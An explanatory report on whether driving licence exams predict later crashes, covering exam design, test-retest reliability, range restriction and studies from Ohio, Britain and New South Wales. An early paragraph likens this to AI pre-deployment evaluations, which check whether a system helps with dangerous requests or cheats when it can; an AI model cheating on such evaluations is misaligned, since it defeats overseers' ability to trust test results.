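# Do competence exams predict real-world safety? Evidence from driver licensing

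## What do driving exams test, and what are they meant to achieve?

Almost every country requires people to pass a driving exam before they can drive unsupervised. The exam normally includes a written or computer theory test on traffic rules and signs, and a road test, during which an examiner sits beside the candidate and notes mistakes. A few countries add a hazard perception test, in which candidates watch video clips of traffic and respond as soon as they notice a danger developing. New drivers are mostly young, and they crash often. *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), the National Academies' review of licensing exams in the United States and abroad, attributes about a third of all deaths among Americans aged 15 to 19 to motor vehicle crashes.

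Predictive validity is how well a test's scores forecast the outcome the test is meant to prevent. For a driving exam that outcome is usually crashes, so people who go on to crash more would get worse scores on an exam with high predictive validity. An exam can be fair, consistent and popular and still lack this property. Face validity is a weaker property, which means that the test looks sensible. For example, British examiners ask candidates how they would carry out a safety check on the car. The National Academies researchers traced this question to a consultation about what people expected to see in the test, and found no specific evidence that it is related to safety.

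Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Before an AI system is released, the developer or an outside evaluator tests its abilities or behaviour in what is called a pre-deployment evaluation. They might set it programming tasks, ask it for help with something dangerous, or put it in a situation where it could cheat. The developer then uses the results to decide whether to release the system and with what safeguards. Like a road test, the evaluation uses a short, observed sample to judge how the system will behave over a long period of use. Driver licensing is a useful comparison because governments have examined drivers for decades and kept crash records on those who passed, so researchers can compare exam results with later crashes. AI systems differ from human drivers, so the comparison may hold only in part.

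### The path to a licence

Ohio is a fairly typical American case. According to the Ohio Bureau of Motor Vehicles' *Ohio Driver Manual* (2023), a person can take an eyesight check and the theory exam from the age of fifteen and a half. The exam has 40 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 75%. Anyone who fails can try again the next day, with no limit on attempts. Those who pass can buy a learner's permit, which lets them drive with an eligible adult in the front passenger seat.

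Supervised practice comes next. The manual requires applicants under 18 to complete 24 hours of classroom or online instruction, 8 hours of driving with a driving school, and 50 hours of driving with a parent or guardian, including at least 10 at night. They must also hold the permit for six months before taking the road test. Passing it earns them a restricted licence. For the first year, unless a parent or guardian is with them, they may carry only one passenger from outside the family and may not drive between midnight and 6 a.m. except for trips such as those to work or school events. This is an example of graduated licensing, in which new drivers gain privileges in stages.

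Ohio used to let applicants aged 18 and over skip most of its training and practice requirements. Governor Mike DeWine said some people waited until they turned 18 and then took the test repeatedly until they passed, the local broadcaster WHIO reported. The state has since extended the requirements to everyone under 21.

Other countries arrange the steps differently. The National Academies review covered 36 of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that theory exams are standard but hazard perception tests are uncommon. Britain has included a hazard perception test in its theory exam since 2002. In Norway, learners must satisfy their own instructor on night driving, slippery roads and two long trips before a state examiner tests them. Colombia has two road tests, one for a provisional licence at 16 and another for a full licence from the age of 21.

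### How examiners score the road test

British driving examiners grade mistakes by how much danger they create. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency's *Guide to assessment and marking* gives the example of a candidate pulling out at a junction. If the candidate looks properly but misjudges the distance of an approaching car, and the car slows down without any risk to safety, that is a driving fault, the least severe kind that counts. If the candidate pulls out without looking effectively, unaware of whether anyone is coming, that is a serious fault because it is potentially dangerous. If the examiner has to step in to prevent a collision, it is a dangerous fault.

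A candidate fails for one serious or dangerous fault, or for 16 driving faults. An examiner can treat a driving fault as serious if the candidate keeps repeating it. In *Driving Tests*, a 2001 paper from Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, Baughan and Sexton reported that fewer than half of one per cent of candidates failed by reaching the limit on driving faults after the authorities introduced it in 1999. At that time, then, nearly every result depended on whether the candidate committed a single serious or dangerous fault during one drive.

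Ohio's road test has two parts, both scored with penalty points. In the first, the candidate drives forward through a 9-by-20-foot box of four markers, steers to one side of a fifth marker, stops, and then reverses through the course. Examiners deduct points for stopping along the way, bumping a marker, misjudging the stopping distance or finishing crooked, and they fail anyone who knocks a marker down. The second part is on the road and covers starting and stopping, turning, backing up, signalling, keeping to the correct lane and following at a safe distance. Under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Driver Licenses* chapter, a candidate who loses more than 25 points in either part fails.

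Most candidates who pass are not close to that line. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed 136,643 people under 25 who took the Ohio road test for the first time in 2018. Those who got a licence lost an average of about 11 points in the on-road part of the test they passed.

### What American exams cover

The National Academies researchers also reviewed the regulations and official websites of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, as they stood in November 2022. Of the 43 jurisdictions with a rule about where the road test takes place, 38 used open roads, and 32 of those explicitly required traffic on the route. Rhode Island and Virginia specified a closed road. The researchers sorted the content of the road tests into five groups: knowing the controls, sitting and looking properly, manoeuvring the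 car, obeying signs and signals, and driving among other road users. Seventeen states explicitly covered all five, while South Dakota listed only manoeuvring.

Most tests seem to take place in daylight, though the evidence for this is less complete. Only 19 states listed any requirement about the time of day, and the researchers often had to work it out by trying to book a test on a state's website. Fourteen of those states kept roughly to office hours, with the last tests ending between 3 and 5 p.m., and three more required daylight. An examiner on that schedule will rarely see how a teenager drives late at night with friends in the car, conditions that Ohio restricts for its newest young drivers.

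Learners often cannot find out how examiners will mark them. Only 24 states published anything about their scoring. The researchers suggest that the others may want to stop people from practising only the manoeuvres that earn marks. In four of the 24, the published scoring conflicted with the published list of what the test covers. The Texas handbook, for example, listed the clutch and turn signals among the things learners should be ready to demonstrate, but the scoring method included neither. The scoring method did include the approach to a corner, which the handbook did not list.

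Twenty-eight states gave a reason for testing the way they do. The researchers classified these reasons using a framework called Goals for Driver Education, which divides what a driver has to master into four levels. The lowest is handling the vehicle, and the next is coping with traffic. The third concerns the trip, including its purpose, the passengers and the driver's state of mind. The fourth concerns the driver's life more broadly, including self-control and a taste for risk. Ten states gave a reason at the first level, 18 reached the second, and none reached the third or fourth.

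Many of the items on the upper two levels are important, but the researchers concluded that an exam cannot reliably measure or score them, so the states should not be judged too harshly for leaving them out. The lack of evidence for what the exams do contain is harder to excuse. Few jurisdictions had evaluated their tests, or at least published an evaluation, and the National Academies concluded that the main justifications for the tests were custom and public expectation.

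Not everyone agrees that the exam's purpose is safety. A former state licensing official on the project's expert panel argued that the test should establish whether someone has the skills to operate a car, which is not necessarily the same as operating it safely. According to this official, legislators and the public see the test as a way to give people mobility. The panel agreed that an exam could both set a safety standard and enable mobility, and that where to put the threshold is a policy choice.

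### Three jobs for one exam

According to the National Academies, an exam could improve safety in three ways. It could keep the highest-risk drivers from getting a licence, push learners to practise more because they know a difficult test is coming, or show learners their weaknesses while they still have time to work on them.

American road tests keep few people out. The National Academies call them "largely symbolic" and cite a figure of 97% of teenagers passing within two attempts, although that figure comes from a study in New South Wales, Australia. Ohio's records are better evidence for the United States. About 30% of the applicants whom Walshe and colleagues followed there failed their first attempt, but 95% of the whole group got a licence, including 99.7% of those who applied at 16 and 84% of those who applied at 21 to 24. A trial in Washington State, part of the same National Academies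 project, found that the skills exam also had "limited predictive value" for identifying high-risk drivers, which limits how useful its scores could be as warnings about people who pass.

Baughan and Sexton argue that the British road test's main function is to make learners practise, since Britain does not require any particular amount of training. They consider an extreme case in which learners book the test only once they are roughly good enough to pass, and luck decides who passes. The result then gives no information about which of these candidates is safer. But someone who had taken only a few lessons would almost certainly fail. If learners know that, they will keep practising until they have a reasonable chance of passing, and the standard of new drivers will be higher than it would be with no test. Baughan and Sexton call this "consequential" validity.

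So an exam can be good at making people practise but bad at telling candidates apart. It can even make them harder to tell apart, because the more it discourages unprepared people from taking it, the more alike those who take it will be. Comparing the crash records of high and low scorers can show whether the exam sorts people well, but not whether everyone would drive worse without it. To find that out, researchers need to compare places or periods with different exams.

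The National Academies found little evidence that current licensing exams influence how much or how well learners practise, although an exam could do so. The rules on retaking the test probably affect this. Louisiana let applicants take the road test up to twice a day until they passed, which rewards persistence at least as much as practice. Minnesota assigned practice driving to those who failed, and required six hours with an instructor after a fourth failure. An exam can also encourage the wrong kind of practice. The British authorities stopped giving test routes to driving instructors, which the National Academies researchers thought sensible because learners might otherwise rehearse them, but instructors tend to learn the routes anyway.

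Giving feedback is the easiest of the three jobs. British examiners tell candidates what faults they made, even if they passed, according to the government's guidance page *Driving test faults and your result*. Drivers who pass may not act on the feedback, since they no longer need to.

### The first months alone

Drivers take the exam immediately before the most dangerous period of their driving lives. A study led by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reported in its *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*, used cameras and software to monitor teenagers' driving. They were eight times more likely to have a collision or near miss in their first three months with a licence than in their last three months on a learner's permit. A more plausible explanation than a sudden loss of skill is that the supervising adult was no longer in the car,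 and that the teenagers began to drive at times, in places and with passengers they had not experienced as learners.

Crash rates then fall. A study of young drivers in New Jersey by the AAA Foundation, a road safety research charity, found 229 crashes per 10,000 licensed drivers in the first month of driving alone, with higher rates among those who started at exactly 17 than among older teenagers. The AAA Foundation (2011) also reviewed earlier work from several countries and described a sharp decline over the first 6 to 18 months, whatever age people begin. It added that what new drivers learn in that time remained largely unknown. Walshe and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, with young Ohio drivers having 29.6 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first two months. That works out at about 15 a month, compared with roughly 11 a month for the rest of the first year.

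The crash rate itself is harder to determine than its trend. The National Academies estimate that about one third of newly licensed teenagers crash in their first year. The Ohio rate is less than half of that, at 143 crashes per 1,000 drivers under 25, but it includes only crashes in police records.

Researchers usually compare groups of drivers by relative risk, the crash rate of one group divided by that of another. A relative risk of 1.25 means a rate 25% higher, and 1 means no difference. In Ohio, people who got their licence at 16 had 26.0 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first two months, compared with 40.6 for those who got it at 18, a relative risk of 0.64. When Walshe and colleagues adjusted for differences in neighbourhood income and education, time on a learner's permit and exam performance, the relative risk rose to 0.73, so those differences accounted for part of the original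 gap.

Rates per licensed driver also leave out exposure, which is how much, when and where a person drives. Someone who passes the exam and never drives will have no crashes. Differences in exposure can distort comparisons between drivers with good and bad exam results. Baughan and Sexton found that new British drivers who had passed with many minor faults tended to drive fewer miles than the others, and less often in the dark, so counting only their crashes would make them look safer than their driving was.

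## How can anyone tell whether an exam predicts crashes?

The obvious method is to compare new drivers' exam results with their later crashes. This is difficult because people who fail do not drive alone, crashes are rare and depend heavily on luck, some people drive far more than others, and learners train for whatever exam they will face. No single kind of study deals with all four problems.

### People who fail are missing from the records

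Licensing authorities do not let people who fail the exam drive alone. Researchers therefore cannot compare their crash rate with that of people who passed, as SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, points out. Researchers can still compare people who passed well with people who barely passed, but this excludes the lowest scorers. The exclusion, called range restriction, makes a test look less predictive than it is.

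A project in Sweden showed how large the effect can be. Swedish learners normally have to pass the theory exam before they can take the road test, but for six months in 2006 the road authority let candidates at six test centres take the road test whether or not they had passed. Wiberg and Sundström (2009), in *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range*, analysed the results of 2,254 of them. The correlation between their theory scores and the number of shortcomings on the road test was -0.28. Correlations run from -1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship, so people with higher theory scores tended to have fewer shortcomings. When the researchers removed everyone who had failed the theory exam, as the normal rules would have done, the correlation shrank to -0.12.

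They also describe a more extreme case from the US Air Force. Among people admitted to a training programme in the normal way, the correlation between the selection test and later performance was 0.18. When the Air Force admitted everyone who had taken the test, the correlation was 0.64.

Statisticians can correct for range restriction if they know how widely scores vary among all candidates and among those who passed. In Sweden, the standard formula changed the correlation from -0.12 to -0.24, which is fairly close to the true figure. But the formula assumes that the relationship is much the same below the pass mark, which is hard to check for people who have never driven alone. Both examples also used another test as the outcome, so neither measured directly how well an exam predicts crashes.

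It is better to find people who failed and drove anyway, as some can in Queensland, Australia. Where retakes are unlimited, researchers can also follow people who failed and later passed. In a study of New Zealand drivers (Hoggarth, 2013), 17% had failed an on-road test at least once before passing, and the risk of a crash in the next two years rose by 33% with each repeat of the test. Following people who eventually pass only partly solves the problem, because those who never pass are still missing and the others may have improved between attempts.

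Another option is to test people who already drive and look at their past crashes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (2020) did this with drivers it had called in for retesting for medical and other reasons. Those who failed had not had significantly more accidents in the previous three years than those who passed. But a driver whose eyesight deteriorated last year may fail the test despite a good record from before then. Research by the psychologist Arthur also found that backward-looking studies, the more common kind, can give different results from studies that track later crashes.

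### Even perfect knowledge of risk would predict crashes poorly

Even if an exam measured every driver's risk exactly, most high-risk drivers would get through the year without a crash, and some very careful drivers would crash through bad luck.

*The Illusive Phenomena in Accident Proneness* (Webb, 1955) illustrated the role of luck with the records of 17,952 US Air Force pilots, who had 7,288 accidents over eight years. If the accidents had happened at random, 1,134 pilots would have had two or more, accounting for a third of all accidents. In fact, 1,360 pilots had two or more. That is more than chance would produce, but anyone who treated every repeat as a sign of a bad pilot would usually have been wrong.

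In the usual model, each person has their own underlying accident rate. The number of accidents they have in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. A driver with a rate of 0.2 accidents a year will have none in most years, one in some years and occasionally two. Bates and Neyman's *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness* traces this model to earlier statisticians.

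This model puts a limit on how well any exam can do. Let m be the average number of crashes per driver, and let c be the coefficient of variation of true risk, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean. The variance of true risk is then m²c². The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so luck adds a further m, and the total variance in crash counts is m + m²c². The share that comes from real differences between drivers is m²c² divided by this total, which simplifies to mc²/(1 + mc²). The highest possible correlation between risk and crashes is the square root of that share:

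maximum correlation = √(mc² / (1 + mc²))

With the Ohio rate of 0.143 crashes a year and c = 0.7, the maximum correlation is about 0.26, so an exam that measured risk perfectly would account for less than 7% of the variation in first-year crash counts. An exam with a correlation of 0.13 would reach half the maximum, though most readers would take 0.13 as a sign of failure.

The value of 0.7 for c is an assumption, because nobody can observe true risk. Researchers can estimate c from how far the variance of crash counts exceeds their mean. Venezian did this in *The Distribution of Automobile Accidents* for drivers in California and North Carolina, and the results imply a c of roughly 0.8 to 1.1 for most groups. At the Ohio crash rate, that would raise the maximum to between 0.29 and 0.38. But most of those drivers were not beginners, and the estimates include differences in how much people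 drove. In Ohio, Walshe and colleagues found that crash counts varied little more than a Poisson distribution would predict. This fits a c of 0.7, which would make the variance only 7% larger than the mean, but it also fits a lower value.

In *Longitudinal Study of California Driver Accident Frequencies I*, Kwong, Kuan and Peck (1976) set out to build the best accident prediction system they could. Their equation used 29 variables, with past accidents and convictions among the useful ones, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.271 with accidents over three years. Venezian's California data imply a maximum correlation of about 0.32 over three years, so if the two groups of drivers were similar, the equation had little room to improve.

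Following drivers for longer raises the maximum because m increases, whereas following more drivers only makes the estimate more precise. At a constant crash rate, three years of Ohio data would raise the maximum from 0.26 to about 0.42. *Bus accident record;The return of accident proneness* reports the same pattern in real records, where correlations between periods were stronger when drivers averaged more accidents. But drivers change, so an exam result becomes less relevant over time. Researchers can also count minor crashes that never reach official records, although this means relying on what drivers report.

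A third option is to measure something that happens more often than crashes. The trial described in *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* uses a smartphone app to record how many times new drivers brake hard per 100 miles. This gives much more data per driver, but it helps only if hard braking predicts crashes well.

### What a relative risk of 1.25 is worth

Imagine 1,000 new drivers with a 12% chance of a crash in their first year, so that 120 of them crash. An exam flags 200 of them as risky, and the flagged drivers have a relative risk of 1.25 compared with the others. The numbers work out roughly like this:

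| | Crash | No crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 29 | 171 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 91 | 709 | 800 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

If the authorities refused to license the 200 flagged drivers, they would keep 29 people who would have crashed off the road, along with 171 who would not have. They would also miss 91 of the 120 drivers who crash. Choosing 200 people at random would have caught 24, so using the exam catches about five more.

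Whether this result is statistically significant depends mainly on how many drivers the researchers follow. With 1,000 drivers, a useless exam would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. With 100,000 drivers, that would almost never happen, so the researchers could correctly report a highly significant result, even though the exam would be no better at identifying which drivers will crash.

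The same problem appears in the New Zealand figures, which cover rarer crashes. Hoggarth notes that 1.2% of the drivers who had failed at least once had a serious crash within two years, compared with 0.7% of those who passed the first time. The drivers who had failed were about 1.7 times as likely to have a serious crash, but almost 99% of them did not have one.

So an exam isn't proved useful just because its correlation with crashes is significant, or useless just because the correlation is weak. The correlation in the imaginary example is only about 0.035. That would be a poor reason to refuse anyone a licence, but it might justify a cheap measure such as an extra lesson for everyone who is flagged. Across a large population, a small reduction in those drivers' crash rate could be worth the cost.

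### Some people drive much more than others

Venezian treats a driver's expected number of crashes as the number of opportunities to crash multiplied by the chance of crashing at each one. Crash records show only the product, so a careful driver who commutes every day can have the same record as a careless one who drives only at weekends. Venezian tentatively estimates that differences in mileage account for about a quarter of the variation in drivers' crash rates, and perhaps more.

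Differences in exposure can bias a comparison in either direction. In Baughan and Sexton's study, low mileage may have hidden some of the risk of drivers who passed with many minor faults. SWOV describes another British study in which such drivers crashed slightly more often, but the study's researchers attributed the difference to those drivers' higher mileage.

The simplest way to account for differences in exposure is to ask people how far they drive and compare crashes per mile. But a mile on a familiar road in daylight is probably less risky than one late at night with friends in the car. Researchers can also choose people whose exposure is similar. *Accident proneness of bus drivers* compares full-time and part-time drivers because those who work full time should all drive roughly similar amounts. When Webb looked only at pilots' training accidents, where age, training, aircraft and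 exposure were much more alike, repeat accidents were no more common than expected by chance. Some of the apparent differences between pilots probably came from what they flew and how often.

Random assignment balances exposure between groups at the start, but an exam may change exposure afterwards. For example, a difficult exam may delay when people get a licence, which would reduce crashes per person even if nobody drove any better. That would not mean the exam had identified dangerous drivers, though a government might still count it as a success.

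### Learners prepare for the exam they will face

If a country introduces a harder exam and crashes fall, the exam may have kept dangerous drivers off the road, or learners may have practised more to pass it. SWOV notes that researchers cannot separate the effect of a test from the effect of training for it.

An assessment can also work as training. Claims Journal's *Teens Who Receive Challenging Road Tests May Be Less Prone to Crashes* (2018) reports on a University of Alabama at Birmingham study in which some teenagers took a demanding on-road assessment before their licence test. Those who took it had an estimated 53% lower crash risk. That is a surprisingly large effect for one assessment, and some of the difference would have existed anyway if the teenagers who completed it were already more cautious.

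Natural experiments can at least measure the combined effect of an exam and the preparation for it. They use changes or differences in rules that affect some people and not others, without random assignment. *Drivers license requirements and road safety* (Cervantes, 2012) compares Mexican municipalities that require a written or driving test with those that require no test. The weakness of this design is that places with stricter exams may also have better roads or more police. Comparing the same places before and after a rule change helps, if nothing else changed at the same time.

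Israel's driving test could help isolate the effect of the pass or fail decision because learners are assigned to examiners effectively at random and do not know in advance who will examine them. Bar and Zussman (2017), in *Identity and Bias*, found that pass rates ranged from 26% for an examiner at the 5th percentile to 62% for one at the 95th. They used the data to study ethnic and gender bias, but the same approach could be applied to crashes. Candidates who get a strict examiner should be as skilled and well prepared, on average, as those who get a lenient one. If the two groups' later crash records differed, the likely cause would be the decision itself, including any delay or extra practice that followed a failure.

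Randomised trials give the clearest evidence about what happens when people do not have to take an exam, and California has run them with drivers renewing their licences. *License Extensions for Clean-Record Drivers* (Kelsey, Janke and colleagues, 1985) compared drivers who renewed in the normal way with drivers who were offered a four-year extension by mail. After four years the extension group had 11% more accidents, but the difference was far from statistically significant. A supplementary analysis estimated a 76% probability that the extensions had caused at least some increase. Because crashes are rare, even a randomised trial can be too small to show whether waiving an exam affects safety.

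*The Effect of Renewal by Mail* (Janke, 1989) reports a trial with almost 500,000 drivers. California randomly assigned some of them to renew their licences by mail and required the others to pass vision and knowledge tests. Over four years, the groups' driving records did not differ significantly overall. But in a small subgroup of drivers whose recent violations or accidents had not yet reached their records when the trial began, those who could skip the tests had more accidents. All of the drivers in the trial already had licences, and they qualified because their recent records looked clean. The result is good evidence about retesting people like them, but weak evidence about examining beginners.

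## Do people who do better on the road test crash less?

People who do better on the road test crash somewhat less, but the clearest difference is between people who fail repeatedly and people who pass the first time. Researchers in Britain, Ohio and New South Wales have each linked the road test records of more than 20,000 new drivers to their later crashes. How well drivers did on the test they passed was a poor predictor of whether they would crash, partly because luck strongly affects the result of a single test.

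### The same candidates, tested twice

Test-retest reliability is how often the same candidate gets the same result when tested twice. To measure it, Baughan and Sexton recruited 366 people who had already booked a British road test and gave them a second one within a few days. The candidates got no results or feedback until they had finished both tests, and the second examiner did not know the first result.

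| | Passed second test | Failed second test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first test | 80 | 57 | 137 |
| Failed first test | 75 | 154 | 229 |
| Total | 155 | 211 | 366 |

In all, 234 candidates, or 64%, got the same result both times. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two completely unrelated tests would also agree quite often. With these pass rates, a candidate would pass both tests by chance 16% of the time and fail both 36% of the time, which makes 52% agreement. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

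kappa = (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.25

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Candidates who had passed the first test had a 58% chance of passing the second, compared with 33% for those who had failed the first.

Baughan and Sexton doubt that differences between examiners explain much of this. When a second British examiner rides along to check the marking, the two very often agree on the result. Examiners may not agree as often in other countries, since pass rates vary widely between Israeli examiners. Examiners may also mark more carefully than usual when they know a colleague is watching.

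They think the main cause is that candidates' driving varies from day to day. Many learners take the test at a stage where they can pass only on a good day. Baughan and Sexton illustrate this with a simplified model in which each candidate makes serious faults at random around their own average rate, following the same Poisson distribution that researchers use for crashes. If a candidate averages λ serious faults per test and a single one means failure, then:

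chance of passing: p = e^(−λ)

chance of the same result twice: p² + (1 − p)²

A candidate who averages half a serious fault per test would pass 61% of the time, but two tests would give the same result only 52% of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses would match. The results would match 83% of the time for someone who averages 0.1 serious faults and 90% of the time for someone who averages three. So the test can be fairly consistent for people who are clearly ready or clearly unready, but not for those in between, who may be a large share of candidates.

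Allowing candidates one serious fault would not solve the problem. In the model, this would raise agreement to 84% for a candidate who averages half a fault, but lower it from 77% to 52% for one who averages two. Baughan and Sexton suggest observing more mistakes instead, either by lengthening the test or by counting less severe mistakes, which are more frequent.

For example, if two learners average 0.5 and 1.5 serious faults per test, and one serious fault means failing, they would pass 61% and 22% of the time. If each makes ten times as many minor faults, and the examiner instead fails anyone who makes ten or more of those, the better driver would pass 97% of the time and the weaker one 7%. The second test would be more consistent, but it would measure safety better only if minor faults are related to accidents.

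Unreliability also limits how well a test result can predict other outcomes. The two British results had a correlation of about 0.25. Under standard assumptions, a test's correlation with another outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so the limit here is about 0.5. Because crashes depend partly on luck, even a perfect exam could have a correlation of at most about 0.26 with first-year crashes at Ohio's crash rate. Multiplying the two limits gives a maximum of about 0.13 for a single pass or fail result, even if examiners were measuring exactly the qualities that make people crash. This figure is rough because it combines British and American data.

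### Minor faults and accidents in Britain

Some earlier evidence suggested that minor faults might matter. *Cohort Study of Learner and Novice Drivers. Part 4* (Maycock and Forsyth, 1997) covered about 29,500 people who took the British test on four days in 1988 and 1989. People who made more mistakes during the test, especially in awareness and anticipation, seemed to have more accidents over the next three years. For some drivers, needing more attempts also seemed to go with more accidents. The British authorities introduced the lenient 16-fault limit because of this evidence, and intended to tighten it if research showed that a stricter limit would fail people with a higher accident risk.

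Baughan and Sexton sent questionnaires to people who had passed the driving test about seven months earlier, asking about accidents in their first six months of driving, and matched 29,559 replies to test records. Drivers with many minor faults on the test did not have noticeably more accidents than those with few. Among men, there was no relationship. The researchers could divide the women into high-fault and low-fault groups with significantly different accident rates, but the link was weak, and being free to choose the dividing line makes such a difference easier to find.

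The picture changed when they took account of how much people drove. They fitted a model of this form:

accidents = miles^b₁ × exp(b₂/age + b₃ × driving in the dark + b₄ × minor faults)

The researchers estimated the b values from the data. Because mileage is raised to a power, someone who drives twice as far need not have twice as many accidents. The coefficient for minor faults was statistically significant. If two drivers were the same age, drove the same distance and drove in the dark equally often, the model predicted more accidents for the one who had made more minor faults.

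Baughan and Sexton tested this further in a later paper, *Do driving test errors predict accidents?* (2002). They got similar results when they left out accidents during low-speed manoeuvres. They also sorted the faults into categories and found "reasonably strong" relationships with accidents, but no good evidence for giving each category its own limit.

Whether these results justify a stricter fault limit depends on the limit's purpose. The unadjusted figures give little reason to tighten it if the aim is to keep people who will have more accidents than others off the road. But if the aim is to make sure that everyone who passes drives safely, the adjusted figures suggest that drivers with many faults need more practice. Baughan and Sexton point out that licensing these drivers relies on them continuing to limit their driving. Nobody knows quite why they do it, and any of them could stop,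 for example after taking a job with a long commute.

The model cannot show what would happen if drivers who made many faults on the test drove more. New drivers who cover more miles have more chances to crash, but they also gain experience, and Baughan and Sexton could not fully separate the two effects. The high-fault drivers might also improve. The adjusted result seems a reasonable basis for advising someone to practise more, but a weaker one for refusing a licence.

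Other British research suggests that a learner's chance of passing and their later accident risk have fairly different causes. For *Accident liability of novice drivers*, West and Hall (1998) collected ratings of 809 learners under 20 before the test, from both the learners and their instructors. Hours of practice, how much the learner relied on instruction, and how good a driver the instructor expected them to become predicted passing fairly well. Learners who scored low on an index of these measures had a 33% chance of passing, compared with 75% for those who scored high.

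Accidents were also related to instructors' ratings of skill and to learners' attitudes. After adjusting for mileage, West and Hall found more accidents among learners who had a more positive attitude to deviant driving. They combined this attitude, the learner's forecast of how safe they would be, and the instructor's forecast of how good a driver the learner would be into one score. The quarter of learners with the worst scores had five times the accident rate of the best quarter in their first six months. The researchers seem to have built and tested the score on the same learners, so the gap would probably shrink in a new group. Still, instructors have much more evidence than examiners because they see a learner over many lessons.

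Comparing men and women shows the same mismatch between test results and crashes. *Equality in the driving test*, a report by TRL (formerly the Transport Research Laboratory), notes that British men pass the road test more often than women but have a higher risk of injury collisions when they start driving.

### Failures and scores in Ohio

Walshe and colleagues set out to study Ohio's training rules for people under 18. Because they linked exam records to police-reported crashes, their data also show whether exam failures and scores predict crashes. About 30% of applicants failed their first attempt, and this rate varied widely with age.

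| Age | Failed first attempt | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.6% | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 30.9% | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 37.5% | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 44.2% | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 43.5% | 27.2 | 130.5 |

Up to the age of 18, the groups that failed more often also crashed more often, but this pattern did not hold for older applicants. Applicants aged 21 to 24 were twice as likely as 16-year-olds to fail the first time, but those who got a licence crashed at almost exactly the same rate. Women failed slightly more often than men (31.4% compared with 28.0%), but their crash rates were practically identical.

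Neighbourhoods where more applicants failed the exam also had higher crash rates. In the areas with the lowest income and education, 38.5% of applicants failed on their first attempt, and drivers had 176 crashes per 1,000 in their first year. In the areas with the highest income and education, 25.4% failed on their first attempt, and drivers had 98 crashes per 1,000 in their first year.

To separate these influences, Walshe and colleagues used a statistical model that included age, neighbourhood, time on a learner's permit, the number of failed attempts and the on-road score from the test the driver passed. Each failed attempt was associated with 8% more crashes over 12 months. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 5% to 12%. At the average crash rate for new drivers in Ohio, that is about 11 extra crashes per 1,000 drivers a year. The increase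 was slightly larger in the first two months, at 11% per failure.

The score on the final test added very little to the prediction of crashes. Over 12 months, the relative risk for each extra penalty point rounded to 1.00, an increase of less than half a per cent. Scores typically differed from the average by about 8 points, which would correspond to at most 4% more crashes. The score may be more useful in the first two months, when each extra point was associated with about 1% more crashes. At that rate, a driver who had only just passed would have about 28% more crashes in that period than one with a perfect score, though few pairs of drivers have scores that far apart.

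Age at licensing and neighbourhood were more strongly associated with crashes than failed attempts were. After adjustment, people who got their licence at 21 to 24 had 28% fewer crashes over 12 months than those who got it at 18, and those who got it at 16 had 19% fewer. Drivers from the neighbourhoods with the lowest income and education had about 39% more crashes than those from the highest. In the model, it took about four failed attempts to match that difference.

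Walshe and colleagues had no data on mileage, which makes all of these figures harder to interpret. Ohio restricts when its youngest drivers can drive and whom they can carry, so 16-year-olds may crash less partly because they make fewer risky trips. People who fail several times may drive less afterwards, as high-fault drivers in Britain did, and the 8% would then understate how unsafe their driving is per mile. If they drive more, perhaps because they need a car for work, the 8% would overstate how unsafe it is.

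### Repeated failure in New South Wales

The DRIVE study in New South Wales, Australia, followed 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 in the first year of a provisional licence. In *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (2011), Boufous and colleagues linked the drivers' questionnaire answers to their test attempts and police-reported crashes. They adjusted for social background, behaviour and how the drivers had learned to drive.

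Drivers who had failed the road test at least four times had a relative risk of crashing of 1.79 compared with those who passed the first time (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.65). The wide interval suggests that the estimate is based on only a few dozen crashes in the high-failure group. The relative risk for women was 2.10 (1.20 to 3.68), but this interval overlaps too much with the overall one to be good evidence of a difference between the sexes.

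These results are compatible with Ohio's. If each failure multiplies the crash rate by 1.08, four failures multiply it by about 1.36, which is within the Australian interval. The increase among Hoggarth's New Zealand drivers was much steeper, at 33% per repeat, but they were older people.

The hazard perception test gave a similar result after fewer failures. Drivers who had failed it at least twice had a relative risk of crashing of 1.83 (interval 1.27 to 2.63). The relative risk was 2.5 for men (1.5 to 4.1) and 5.53 for people from rural and remote areas (1.63 to 18.71), but the rural interval is too wide to show how large the increase is.

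Later summaries have sometimes made this finding seem broader than it is. Austroads' *Understanding hazard perception key to improving novice driver safety* (2026), a statement from the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, links crashes to needing "multiple attempts". In the review it describes, *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, Raftery and Wundersitz (2026) conclude that the strongest evidence separates safer from less safe drivers only when people need at least three attempts. This evidence does not justify treating a learner who fails once and then passes as dangerous.

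The National Academies also cite the DRIVE study for their figure that 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts, but there are good reasons not to rely on that figure. Everyone in the study already had a provisional licence, so it cannot give a pass rate for all the people who try. The figure is also hard to reconcile with more recent ones for New South Wales from the car sales website Carsales, which reports that 58.5% pass the first time and about 4% take the test five times or more. If 97% passed within two attempts, no more than 3% could take the test a third time. The test may have changed since the study, but the gap is large.

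In Ohio, most people who failed before getting a licence had failed only once, which implies that roughly nine in ten applicants passed within two attempts. So the National Academies are probably right that most American applicants pass quickly, even though the figure they cite is unsuitable.

### Why repeated failure may mean more than the final score

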